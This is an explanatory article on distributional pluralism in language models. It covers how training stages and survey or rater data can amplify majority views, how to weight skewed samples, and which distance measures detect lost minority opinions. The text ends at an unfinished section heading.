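# Training a model to match a population's distribution of views, and the risk of majority bias

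## What it means for a model to match a population's views

Distributional pluralism means that a language model gives each answer to a question about as often as a stated group of people does. The idea comes from pluralistic alignment, a branch of AI alignment research. Alignment is the work of making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, and most of its training methods combine many people's judgements into one preferred response. When people disagree, the model may end up expressing a single view and leaving out the others.

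For example, in spring 2021 the polling organisation Pew Research Center asked people in 17 advanced economies how good a job the European Union was doing of dealing with global climate change. Among Americans, 6% answered very good, 56% somewhat good, 24% somewhat bad and 8% very bad, while 6% didn't know or refused to answer (Pew Research Center, *Topline questionnaire*, 2021). The question is now part of GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of 2,556 multiple-choice questions that Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compiled from Pew's surveys and the World Values Survey in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) used the question in *No Preference Left Behind* to illustrate their training method, Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO).

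Suppose a model answers the question 1,000 times and always gives the most popular answer, "somewhat good". None of its outputs represent the 44% of Americans who answered differently.

Another model blends opinions. If "very bad" counts as 1 and "very good" as 4, the average among Americans who gave an opinion is about 2.6, slightly on the good side of the midpoint. The blending model therefore produces 1,000 versions of "a mixed record, on balance more good than bad", an option Pew didn't offer. Worse, it would give nearly the same reply for a public split evenly between "very good" and "very bad", whose average would be 2.5.

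In 1,000 answers, the matching model outputs "very good" about 60 times, "somewhat good" 560 times, "somewhat bad" 240 times and "very bad" 80 times, and gives no opinion about 60 times. Only a large number of answers can show whether a model has this distribution. Yao and colleagues print one sample answer per method for the climate question, and the one from their GDPO model is "very bad job", the view of 8% of the population. This shows that the model can produce a minority answer, but not how often it does, because a model that always answered "very bad" would have produced the same sample.

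### The definition, and two other kinds of pluralism

The standard definition comes from Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*. A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a reference population if, for a given prompt, it is as likely to provide any particular response as that population is. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the condition as

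P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where x is the question, y an answer and g the stated group of people. The left side is the model's probability of giving answer y, and the right side is the share of humans in the group who give it.

A match is always defined for a particular group. Germans, asked the same question in the same survey, answered 8% very good, 41% somewhat good, 36% somewhat bad and 11% very bad, with 4% giving no opinion. A model that matches Americans perfectly would answer "somewhat good" 15 percentage points too often for Germany. Wu and Bodhwani point out that the human side of the formula is also an estimate, because it comes from a sample of respondents. A model can also match the whole group without matching its subgroups. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two subgroups of equal size, where 80% of one and 20% of the other favour option A. A model that swaps the two figures still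 gets the overall 50% right.

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish distributional pluralism from two other aims that people easily confuse with it. An Overton-pluralistic model (named after the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable) presents all the reasonable answers together. On the climate question, every reply would set out the case for each verdict, so the case for "very bad" would appear every time rather than 8 times in 100. A steerably pluralistic model adopts a perspective on request, such as that of a German environmentalist, but it can do so and still get the spread of opinion badly wrong. When Durmus and colleagues asked a model how someone from Russia would judge sex between unmarried adults, it assigned 73.9% to "morally unacceptable" and 0.5% to "morally acceptable". Among actual Russians, the figures were about 31% and 42.1%. The request changed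 the model's answer, but the result was closer to a stereotype than to the views of the Russian public.

### What the matching is for

The most obvious use is simulation. Researchers want to test a questionnaire on a model before paying human respondents, estimate how the public would react to a new policy, or fill a simulated society with agents whose opinions vary as real people's do. A model that gives only the most common answer is useless for this, even if it identifies that answer correctly. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) likewise argues that the useful target in such settings is often the spread of opinion in the population rather than one representative answer.

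If very many people consult the same model and it gives them all one opinion, their own opinions may converge on it. Durmus and colleagues list this homogenising of beliefs among the risks that led them to build their dataset. They also found that a common view was nearly missing from their model's answers. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of the Americans surveyed, 48.67% of the Turks and 83.08% of the Russians chose it.

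Neither reason makes matching right for every product. Sorensen and colleagues give customer support as an example where nobody wants answers to vary from one sample to the next, and the objections to proportional targets go further.

### How a model puts probabilities on answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To produce a reply, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. So the model defines a probability distribution over replies, even though a user sees only one.

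With multiple-choice questions, researchers can read that distribution directly. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) show the model a survey question with lettered options and record the probability of each letter as the next token. They ignore all other tokens and rescale the letters' probabilities to sum to one. Suppose a model gives the five climate answers probabilities of 0.03, 0.28, 0.12, 0.04 and 0.03, and spreads the remaining 0.50 over tokens that are not answers. Dividing each figure by 0.50 gives 6%, 56%, 24%, 8% and 6%, which matches the population exactly. Losing half the probability this way is realistic. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) found that models with no training beyond the first stage put only about 50% on valid answers. Small choices in this procedure change the distribution the model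 has to match. Santurkar and colleagues handle refusals separately, and if the 6% who gave no opinion on the climate question are removed, "somewhat good" rises from 56% to about 60%.

### What each training stage does

In the first stage, pretraining, developers adjust the model to predict each next token in a huge body of text. They minimise cross-entropy, which for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the climate question appears many times in the text and the answers after it follow the American shares, the lowest possible average loss is about 1.21 (in natural logarithms), which the model reaches when its probabilities equal those shares. A model that puts 96% on "somewhat good" and 1% on each of the other answers has an average loss of about 2.05, because the loss is 4.6 each time another answer appears.

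Sorensen and colleagues argue in *Position* that pretraining may for this reason teach a model distributional pluralism with respect to the people who wrote its training text. Those people are mostly internet users, not the adults of any country. Sorensen and colleagues add that overfitting, where a model memorises its data, complicates this argument.

Next, in supervised fine-tuning, developers train the pretrained model on example prompts and replies so that it answers questions instead of just continuing text. The loss is normally still cross-entropy, so whether the model keeps minority views depends on the examples. Training on a hundred replies in the American proportions moves the model towards those proportions, whereas training on one approved reply moves it towards that reply.

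Many developers then train the model on comparisons between outputs. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how evaluators choose the output they prefer from each pair, and how a separate reward model learns from these choices to score any output. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then adjusts the language model so that its outputs earn high scores. Researchers call the model being adjusted the policy, which means a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. They usually add a penalty for diverging from the reference model, the version from which this stage began. The score itself does not reward the model for answering "somewhat bad" 24 times in 100.

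Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a reward model. It is one of a family of methods that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as pursuing the RLHF objective directly from pairs of responses. For each pair, training raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, both relative to the reference model. When one rater prefers "somewhat good" to "somewhat bad" and another prefers the reverse, the two pairs push the model in opposite directions, and Yao and colleagues found that the result skews towards the majority.

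Measurements before and after these later stages fit the theory fairly well. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen and colleagues compared pretrained models with instruction-tuned versions from the same developers. On GlobalOpinionQA, the gap between model and human answers (zero is a perfect match) rose from 0.094 to 0.270 for Google's Gemma 3 12B and from 0.108 to 0.163 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. These are small open models, and the comparison combines all the later stages, so it doesn't show which of them widened the gap. It also measures how well the spread of answers survives, rather than whose opinions the model resembles. Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of RLHF training and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) reports that many papers audit such mismatches but few try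 to correct them through training.

### Three meanings of majority bias

People who complain of majority bias in a model may have any of three faults in mind.

Majority amplification occurs when a model gives the majority view a higher probability than the share of the population that holds it. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model tuned on human feedback, typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, including on questions where people are plainly divided. Preference collapse is the extreme case, in which the model gives minority preferences almost no probability.

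Sampling bias occurs when the people who supplied the answers or ratings differ from the reference population, so the target is wrong before training starts. Santurkar and colleagues note that almost none of the crowdworkers behind InstructGPT, a related set of OpenAI models, were aged 65 or over, and that people of that age were among the groups whose opinions all nine models in their study reflected poorly. They do not claim that the shortage of older crowdworkers caused the poor match, since OpenAI has not published who rated outputs for its production systems.

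A model that matches a population perfectly gives each view its true share, including the prejudiced and false ones. One item in GlobalOpinionQA asks whether "men make better business executives than women do". A model that matches a country on this item will agree with the statement as often as the people of that country do. Whether that is a fault depends on the use. A simulated survey needs those answers, but an assistant that advises on hiring should not give them.

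Fixing one of these problems may leave the others in place, or even expose them. For example, a model might reject the statement about executives 99% of the time after training on data that came almost entirely from people under 40. Training it to reproduce the share of each answer in that data removes the amplification, but the shares still mostly reflect that age group's views. Reweighting the data by age brings the target closer to the whole population. If older people in that country agree with the statement more often, the model will now agree with it more often too, and a filter that blocks answers that agree would undo the match.

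## Choosing the population and estimating its views

Before developers can train a model to match a population's views, they have to choose the population and find out what its members think. Either step can leave a minority underrepresented.

### Choosing whose views count

Suppose a city government wants a model that reflects opinion on whether to expand the city's car-free streets, a question Wu and Bodhwani use as an illustration. The obvious population is the city's residents, but the change would also affect people who drive in from the suburbs, and it would matter especially to people with limited mobility, who may be few. For a general chatbot, there are more populations to choose from. Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, ask whether the target should reflect global users, local communities, domain experts or historically marginalised groups. They treat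 this as a policy choice that statistics alone cannot settle.

The choice decides who counts as a minority. In the survey data of Durmus and colleagues, putting a strong economy above a good democracy is a minority view in the United States (41%) and a large majority view in Russia (83%). If the reference population combines the two countries, the view remains a minority view only when Americans make up more than about 79% of the total. Wu and Bodhwani write the general rule as

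P_H(y | x) = Σ_g w_g P_H(y | x, g)

where w_g is group g's share of the population. The rule works only if everyone belongs to exactly one group. Nobody can add up the figures for women and for people over 65 this way, because older women would count twice.

Another option is to match the people who use AI. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) wanted annotators (people who judge model outputs) who mirrored the users of generative AI in five countries. In the Indian group they balanced towards this target, two thirds were aged 18 to 34 and about 6% were 55 or over. A view held by everyone aged 55 or over in that group, and by nobody else, would have a share of about 6%.

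Whether a pool of raters is biased also depends on the choice of reference population. The model that Durmus and colleagues tested was trained on human feedback mainly from North Americans, whose demographics roughly matched the US census. These raters are a reasonable sample of the US population but a severely biased sample of the model's users worldwide.

### Surveys and preference datasets

Researchers can estimate a population's views from opinion surveys or from preference datasets, in which people choose between chatbot responses. The table gives the size and reach of five sources. The figures for OpinionQA come from Santurkar and colleagues, those for GlobalOpinionQA from Durmus and colleagues, those for the World Values Survey from *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), and those for PRISM and Community Alignment from Zhang and colleagues.

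| Source | Contents | People | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 1,498 questions from 15 surveys | 2,524 to 10,221 per survey | United States, in English |
| GlobalOpinionQA | 2,556 questions with answer shares by country | Respondents to two cross-national surveys | Many countries |
| World Values Survey, latest wave | Questions on social, political and religious values | More than 1,000 per country | 66 countries and regions, over 50 translations |
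| PRISM | 27,172 comparisons of responses | 1,500 | 99% in English |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons of responses | 3,603 | US, France, Italy, Brazil and India; 66% not in English |

OpinionQA has the most careful sampling of the five for a single country. Its questions come from Pew's American Trends Panel, a standing group of about 10,000 people. Pew picks addresses at random from the US Postal Service's delivery list and invites the households to join. It reaches people without internet access by phone or gives them tablets. Each person's answers come with demographic details and a weight, so a researcher can calculate a target for the whole country or for any of 60 groups. SubPOP, a later survey dataset, also lets researchers compare subpopulations.

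GlobalOpinionQA covers many more countries in less detail. It takes 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. For each country, Durmus and colleagues divide the number of respondents who chose an option by the number who answered the question. This weights every respondent equally. It also produces only one distribution per country, so building a target for a subgroup, such as older Germans, requires the original survey files.

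The World Values Survey's organisers translate the questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of a country's people speak as their first language, so smaller linguistic minorities may have no version in their own language. National samples are roughly similar in size, so pooling the raw answers into a "world" population would give a country of 5 million people about as much influence as one of 200 million.

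Preference datasets are closer than social surveys to what a chatbot does. Zhang and colleagues object that nobody knows exactly how the general attitudes in surveys translate into preferences for particular model responses. But a choice between responses is harder to interpret as an opinion than a survey answer is. For example, one Community Alignment annotator said they chose a response partly for its "measured advice", which could describe its tone or its position.

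For PRISM, published in 2024, Kirk and colleagues asked people to talk to models about their values. The dataset includes a subset of 473 people from the US and the UK, balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. Only one person judged each prompt, though, so the data can't show how a population divides over a given prompt. Zhang and colleagues designed Community Alignment to fill this gap, with at least ten people judging each of 2,582 prompts. Ten people can still miss a minority preference. If 8% of the population prefers a certain kind of answer, there is a 43% chance that none of ten randomly chosen annotators does.

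### Correcting a skewed pool with weights

Most pools of raters contain too many people from some groups and too few from others. Survey researchers correct for this with weights.

For example, a pool of 1,000 raters might have 800 people from group A and 200 from group B, even though the population they were drawn from is half A and half B. If 30% of the raters in group A (240 people) and 70% of those in group B (140 people) agree with a statement, the raw agreement rate is 380 out of 1,000, or 38%.

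The correction is to weight each group's answers by its share of the population divided by its share of the pool. Group A's weight is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, and group B's is 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. The 240 people in A who agree then count as 150, and the 140 in B count as 350, for a total of 500 out of a weighted 1,000, or 50%. A model that matched the raw figure of 38% would have understated support for the view by 12 percentage points.

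The correction has a cost, because the estimate now leans heavily on 200 people. The usual measure of this cost is the effective sample size, for which the survey statistician Leslie Kish proposed the formula

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The weights sum to 1,000, and their squares sum to 800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5² = 1,562.5. Dividing 1,000² by 1,562.5 gives 640, so by this rule the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 640 people sampled evenly. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically falls from the truth by chance, rises from about 1.6 points to 2.0.

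Zhang and colleagues instead used an algorithm to pick a subset of annotators in each country whose mix of age, gender and ethnicity came close to the target. The subset is easy to train on because everyone in it counts equally, but selection discards data. In the example above, a balanced subset would keep all 200 people from B and only 200 from A, for a total of 400, while weighting gives an effective sample size of 640. In France, Zhang and colleagues kept 225 of 505 annotators.

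Both methods assume that the members of a group who are in the pool resemble those who are not. Suppose the 200 raters from group B are unusually well educated, and only 55% of group B as a whole agrees with the statement. The true figure for the population is then 42.5%. The weighted estimate of 50% is off by 7.5 points and the raw estimate of 38% by 4.5, so weighting has made the target less accurate. Community Alignment has a similar skew in education. Half of its French annotators had at least some graduate education, and Zhang and colleagues left education out of the matching because it was so hard to balance. They warn users not to treat the balanced subsets as fully representative samples.

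### How noisy small groups are

Even a random sample gives a poor estimate of how common a rare view is if the sample is small. The standard error of a share p estimated from n people is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a view that 8% of people hold, a sample of 50 gives a standard error of √(0.08 × 0.92 / 50), or about 3.8 percentage points, which is nearly half of the share being estimated.

On average, 4 of the 50 people would hold the view. But in almost one in four such samples, 2 or fewer would, so the estimate would be 4% or less. A model that matched this estimate exactly would give the minority at most half its true share, and testing the model against the same estimate would not reveal the error. Reducing the standard error to 1 percentage point would take a sample of about 740 people.

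Even large datasets often include groups of only about 50 people. Of Community Alignment's 1,192 Indian annotators, only 4.2%, or about 50, were 55 or over. In OpinionQA's smallest survey, a group that makes up 2% of the sample also has about 50 people. Wu and Bodhwani point out that dividing respondents further, such as by gender, age and religion together instead of by gender alone, may leave far fewer people for each estimate.

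Statisticians can make estimates for small groups more stable by using data from similar groups, for instance by assuming that older Indians partly resemble other Indians. This pulls a small group's figures towards everyone else's, which improves them if the group is typical. It makes them worse if the group really is different, which is when a separate target matters most.

### People and answers that are missing altogether

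Weighting can increase the influence of a group with few members in the pool, but it can't represent a group with none. Community Alignment's annotators all needed basic English, because the instructions were in English and the staff who checked the work read explanations in English. Weighting therefore can't recover the preferences of Brazilians or Indians who speak no English. Age caused a similar problem, since many annotators over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. The only real remedy is more recruitment. Zhang and colleagues ran a second round aimed at underrepresented groups, and Pew provides tablets to offline households for the same purpose.

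A view can also be missing from a preference dataset even when people who hold it are among the annotators, because annotators can only choose among the responses they are shown. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If the model that writes the candidates produces only secular replies, religious annotators will pick the secular reply they like best, and the data will record that as their preference.

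Zhang and colleagues first surveyed 15,000 people in the five countries to find out how often this happens. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four responses to each. In most sets, the responses varied along two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had found in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy. Preferences in every country centred on the middle of both dimensions, but a substantial number of people fell in each of the four corners.

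Zhang and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had GPT-4o classify the responses. In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell in the secular, self-expressive corner, a range that covered only 41% of the human scores. This lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

Researchers usually produce candidates by sampling several responses independently from a model. When Zhang and colleagues drew sets of four this way, on average only 15% of the sets contained a response with traditional values and 30% contained one with survival values. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of each word more random, did not reliably help, since differently worded responses can express the same values.

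Their remedy, negatively correlated sampling, makes a response less likely to enter the set if a similar one is already there. In practice, they asked one model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional response rose to 60%, and the share with a survival response rose to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither value.

Varying the candidate responses made a large difference to training. Zhang and colleagues took prompts from PRISM and, again using GPT-4o, labelled the preferred response in each comparison according to one value at a time. They trained Llama models on these labelled comparisons and measured how often the trained model's responses expressed the value better than the original model's, where 50% means no change. When the goal was traditional values and the final training step was DPO, the 8-billion-parameter model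 scored 48.9% with candidates sampled independently from one model, 56.3% with PRISM's original candidates from 21 different models, and 81.2% with deliberately varied candidates from one model. Gains were smaller for secular values, which models already tend to express, with scores between about 54% and 70%.

The experiment supports the negative finding better than the positive one. The models had almost nothing to learn from when the candidates were alike, even with a consistent judge choosing the labels. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the remedy on only two value dimensions. They also trained each model towards a single value, so the scores don't show whether a model could learn to express several values in the right proportions.

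Varied candidate replies don't guarantee an accurate estimate of how many people hold each view. If 40% of people want a religious reply, and the set has one religious reply and three secular ones, the other 60% may divide evenly among the secular replies. Each secular reply then gets 20%, and the religious minority's choice looks like the most popular view. To estimate each view's share, a researcher has to account for the other replies in the set.

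### What happens when raters disagree

When several people judge the same item, developers often keep only the majority verdict, which can produce majority amplification in the data itself. Suppose 30% of people find a certain kind of joke offensive, and three randomly chosen people rate each joke. The chance that at least two of them find it offensive is 21.6%, so that is the share of jokes labeled offensive. With eleven raters per joke, the share falls to about 8%. Adding raters makes the problem worse because the majority among them is then more likely to match the majority of the population.

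*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, a paper by Ali, Zhao and colleagues from the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, reports a test of how such choices change a trained model. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, using a five-point scale. There were 1,761 responses in total, each rated by about three people, and raters gave different scores in 85% of cases.

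Some of the disagreement was between groups. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train separate models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups, and repeated this with seven base models. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on ratings from liberals and from white participants scored about 5 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on ratings from conservatives and from Black participants, respectively. In all three contrasts, the model trained on ratings from the group that had judged the original responses more harshly scored better. The make-up of the rater pool therefore affects a model's behaviour even when the prompts and responses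 stay the same, though these effects are modest.

How the developers handled disagreement had larger effects. Ali and colleagues trained models on five versions of the toxicity ratings and compared each with an untrained control:

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority vote | −0.158 |
| Keep one rater's rating | −0.146 |
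| Keep only items with full agreement | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Part of this difference could come from having more data, since there are 5,475 individual toxicity ratings but at most 1,761 majority verdicts, and only about 260 responses on which all raters agreed. Averaging is a fairer comparison with majority voting because both leave one label per response, and it reduced toxicity nearly as much as keeping every rating. Averages preserve some information about how strongly people objected, which a majority vote can discard. Ali and colleagues found a similar loss when they reduced the five-point scale to two options and the effect shrank from −0.242 to −0.198.

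Lower toxicity, however, does not measure success at distributional pluralism. Keeping one randomly chosen rater's judgement preserves each view's share on average, so a view held by 30% of raters gets about 30% of the labels. Yet this method came fourth out of five in the test. Averaging came second, although it turns a split between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" into a neutral rating that nobody gave. The study is good evidence that discarding disagreement loses useful information, but it did not measure whether any of the models kept minority views at their true share.

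### Why a target needs a date

Opinions change, as Durmus et al. and Ratto et al. note, so a target distribution describes a population at one time. OpinionQA's surveys ran from April 2017 to July 2021. Its questions about driverless vehicles date from May 2017, so a model that matches the answers perfectly will express what Americans thought at that time. Treating the whole dataset as "American opinion" also combines answers from different years, which may not be comparable.

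According to *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), a new wave of the World Values Survey appears only every 5 to 10 years. Most of its questions stay the same between waves, so researchers can measure how far a view has moved. With two samples of 1,000 people, a rise from 8% to 12% is easy to detect, at about three times the standard error of the difference. With two samples of 50, the standard error is about 6 points, larger than the 4-point rise, so researchers couldn't tell that a small group's views had shifted this much and that its target was out of date.

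## Measuring the match and checking for lost minority views

Researchers with a target distribution still need to measure how far a model's answers are from it. They usually compute a distance for each question and average over the questions. A model can score well on this average even if it has dropped a minority view entirely. The score also depends on how the researchers elicit the model's answers.

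### Four distances

The American answers on the EU and climate change were 6% very good, 56% somewhat good, 24% somewhat bad, 8% very bad and 6% no opinion. Three faulty models show how the distances differ. The majority-only model always answers "somewhat good". The uniform model gives each of the five answers 20% of the time. The erasing model matches the population except that it moves all 8 points from "very bad" to "somewhat good".

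The simplest measure is total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ_y |P(y) − Q(y)|

where P(y) is the share of the population that gives answer y and Q(y) is the model's probability of giving it. The result is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The majority-only model scores 0.44, the uniform model 0.40 and the erasing model 0.08, by far the best of the three. Total variation counts every misplaced point equally. Moving 8 points from "somewhat good" to "somewhat bad" would also cost 0.08, though every view would survive.

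KL divergence, from population to model, is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_y P(y) ln(P(y) / Q(y))

It penalises a model for giving low probability to answers that people do give. For the erasing model, the "very bad" term is 0.08 × ln(0.08 / 0), which is infinite. The majority-only model's divergence is also infinite, so the measure is the same whether a model loses one view or four. The reverse divergence, KL(Q ‖ P), averages over the answers the model gives, so an answer it never gives drops out of the sum. The erasing model then scores 0.09, again the best of the three.

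The erasing model could avoid the infinite penalty by giving "very bad" a probability of just 0.1%. Its divergence from population to model would then fall to 0.28, better than the uniform model's 0.40, even though the 8% minority would still have only one eightieth of its share. Language models rarely give an answer a probability of exactly zero, and researchers who count sampled answers often add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. In practice, then, KL divergence is less reliable for detecting lost minority views than the formula suggests.

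Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids infinities by comparing each distribution with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

The square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence is the Jensen-Shannon distance. With logarithms to base 2, both run from 0 to 1. Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to say which of the two they report and which base they used, since the numbers differ a lot. For example, the erasing model has a divergence of 0.04 but a distance of 0.20. Losing a view completely adds only half that view's share to the divergence, so losing a small minority's view barely raises it.

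Wasserstein distance is for answers with a natural order. It multiplies each bit of misplaced probability by the number of steps it has to move along the scale:

W(P, Q) = Σ_k |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|

where F_P(k) is the share of the population that chose option k or any option below it, and F_Q(k) is the same for the model. "No opinion" has no place on a scale from very bad to very good, so it has to be left out and the other shares rescaled. "Very bad" then has 8.5%, and the erasing model moves it two steps, for a distance of 0.17. Moving it one step, to "somewhat bad", would cost half as much, whereas total variation would be the same in both cases. That makes sense if the researcher cares about roughly where opinion lies. But it also means that a model can soften an extreme minority's view into a moderate one at little cost.

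| Model | Total variation | KL, population to model | Jensen-Shannon distance | Wasserstein | Probability of "very bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-only | 0.44 | infinite | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0% |
| Uniform | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 20% |
| Erasing | 0.08 | infinite | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0% |

The choice of measure can change a study's conclusion. The uniform model beats the majority-only model on total variation but loses to it on Wasserstein distance. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with real models. Its base models (models that have had only pretraining) beat a uniform guess in 20 of 21 comparisons on Wasserstein distance, but in only 11 of 21 on total variation. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) also reports that Jensen-Shannon divergence ranked models differently from a chi-square measure,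 which is more sensitive to relative errors on rare answers.

A low distance doesn't guarantee that the model gets the most popular answer right. If a population splits 52 to 48 and the model splits 49 to 51, the total variation distance is only 0.03, but the model ranks the wrong answer first. *RADIUS* (2026) found that improvements on a distributional score often came with this kind of mistake, and proposed testing the ranking of answers separately.

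### What to report beside the distance

The most direct check for a lost minority view is to divide the model's probability for each answer by the population's share. A ratio of 1 means the two are equal. For "very bad", the ratio is 0 in the erasing model and 2.5 in the uniform model, which overstates this minority and understates "somewhat good" (0.36). Some theoretical work sets a minimum for this ratio, called the proportionality level, alpha. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting missing and rare answers alongside the overall distance, which also helps catch lost minority views.

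Like the human share, the model's share is unreliable when it comes from few answers. A view with a true probability of 8% has an 8% chance of not appearing in 30 sampled answers, so a view that seems lost could be missing by chance. With 100 answers, that chance falls to about 0.02%. Averaging the ratios over many questions would bring back the original problem, because a view at twice its human share would cancel out a view at zero. Counting the views that fall below some level, such as half their human share, is more informative.

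Errors can also cancel out between groups. In Wu and Bodhwani's example of the swapped subgroups, total variation is zero for the whole population but 0.6 within each group. Researchers therefore need to measure the distance separately for each group, then decide how to summarise the results. If nine groups have an error of 0.05 and the tenth has 0.45, the plain average is 0.09. If the tenth group makes up 2% of the population, the average weighted by group size is under 0.06. Of these summaries, researchers can only tell from the worst-case figure, 0.45, that the model fails for one group.

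The worst-case error can mislead because the group with the largest measured error is often just the group with the fewest respondents. Showing group sizes next to the errors helps. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) does this for the European Social Survey by plotting the error for each demographic group, sorted from rarest to most common.

It is also useful to compare the groups with each other. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured how far apart six groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Protestants, were in their answers, and how far apart models placed them. Base models shrank the differences to about 70% of their real size. Post-trained models, which have been through later stages of training, roughly doubled them. A post-trained model may therefore give a minority group distinctive views but exaggerate how much they differ from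 other groups' views.

All of these checks test one question at a time, but a minority is often a group that dissents on several questions together. Suppose 10% of people reject the majority view on each of two questions, and they are the same people. A model that gives the dissenting answer 10% of the time on each question, independently, matches the population perfectly on each one, but only 1% of its simulated people dissent on both, rather than 10%. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) used World Values Survey data from six countries and concluded that metrics that treat answers independently overestimate the match. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* therefore compares the correlations between answers as well as the distribution of each one.

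### Three ways to read a distribution from a model

Researchers can read the probabilities the model gives to the answer letters, ask the question many times and count the answers, or ask the model to state what percentage of people would choose each option. These methods often give very different distributions for the same model and question.

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2025), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested language models with a biased coin. They told the models the coin's probability of landing heads and asked for a simulated flip. The probability of the token "H" should have matched the figure in the prompt, but it was often far off. The models did much better when they wrote out 30 flips in a row or stated the probability directly.

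Meister and colleagues then asked five models to answer as members of particular groups, such as Democrats or people from a given country. They used 100 questions each from OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, plus a new dataset in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read various books. The table gives the average total variation between the models' answers and the groups' real answers. A uniform guess scored 0.363.

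| Model | Stated percentages | Sequence of 30 answers | Answer-token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not measured |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not measured |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Every answer-token result is worse than a uniform guess, and every other result is better. Much of the earlier evidence on whose opinions models reflect, including Santurkar and colleagues' and Durmus and colleagues' work, relies on answer-token probabilities. Meister and colleagues argue that this method underestimates how well models can represent groups. They also warn against reading too much into the better scores. On the two datasets where crowdworkers guessed the same groups' opinions, the workers scored 0.250 and GPT-4's stated percentages scored 0.204. Guesses about what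 other people think are not an adequate replacement for a survey.

A model writing a sequence of 30 answers can see the letters it has already produced and balance them, which it can't do when asked in 30 separate conversations. Short sequences are also noisy. Meister and colleagues calculated that 30 draws from the true human distribution would be 0.115 away from it on average, so part of the gap between sequences and stated percentages comes from the small number of draws.

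Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested whether separate calls to a model reproduce a distribution. They told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When asked to describe the distribution, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. Describing it was easy because the prompt contained the figures, but the result was similar on 100 OpinionQA questions where the model had to supply the figures itself. Pooling GPT-4o's answers under 100 personas gave a total variation distance of 0.46 from Pew's results, compared with 0.22 when it was asked once for the percentages.

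They also tested 100 combinations of persona and question, repeating each one 50 times. In 57 combinations, the answer never changed. One real person might be just as consistent, but each persona was only a list of six attributes, including age, race and party, and people who share all six still disagree with one another.

Other benchmarks found similar results. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), the Jensen-Shannon divergence from World Values Survey answers was about 0.04 when models stated a distribution and 0.23 to 0.38 when they gave single answers. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models were more accurate when they stated a distribution than when their answers were sampled, but models trained specifically on human behaviour were an exception.

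### Why Mongolia scored so well

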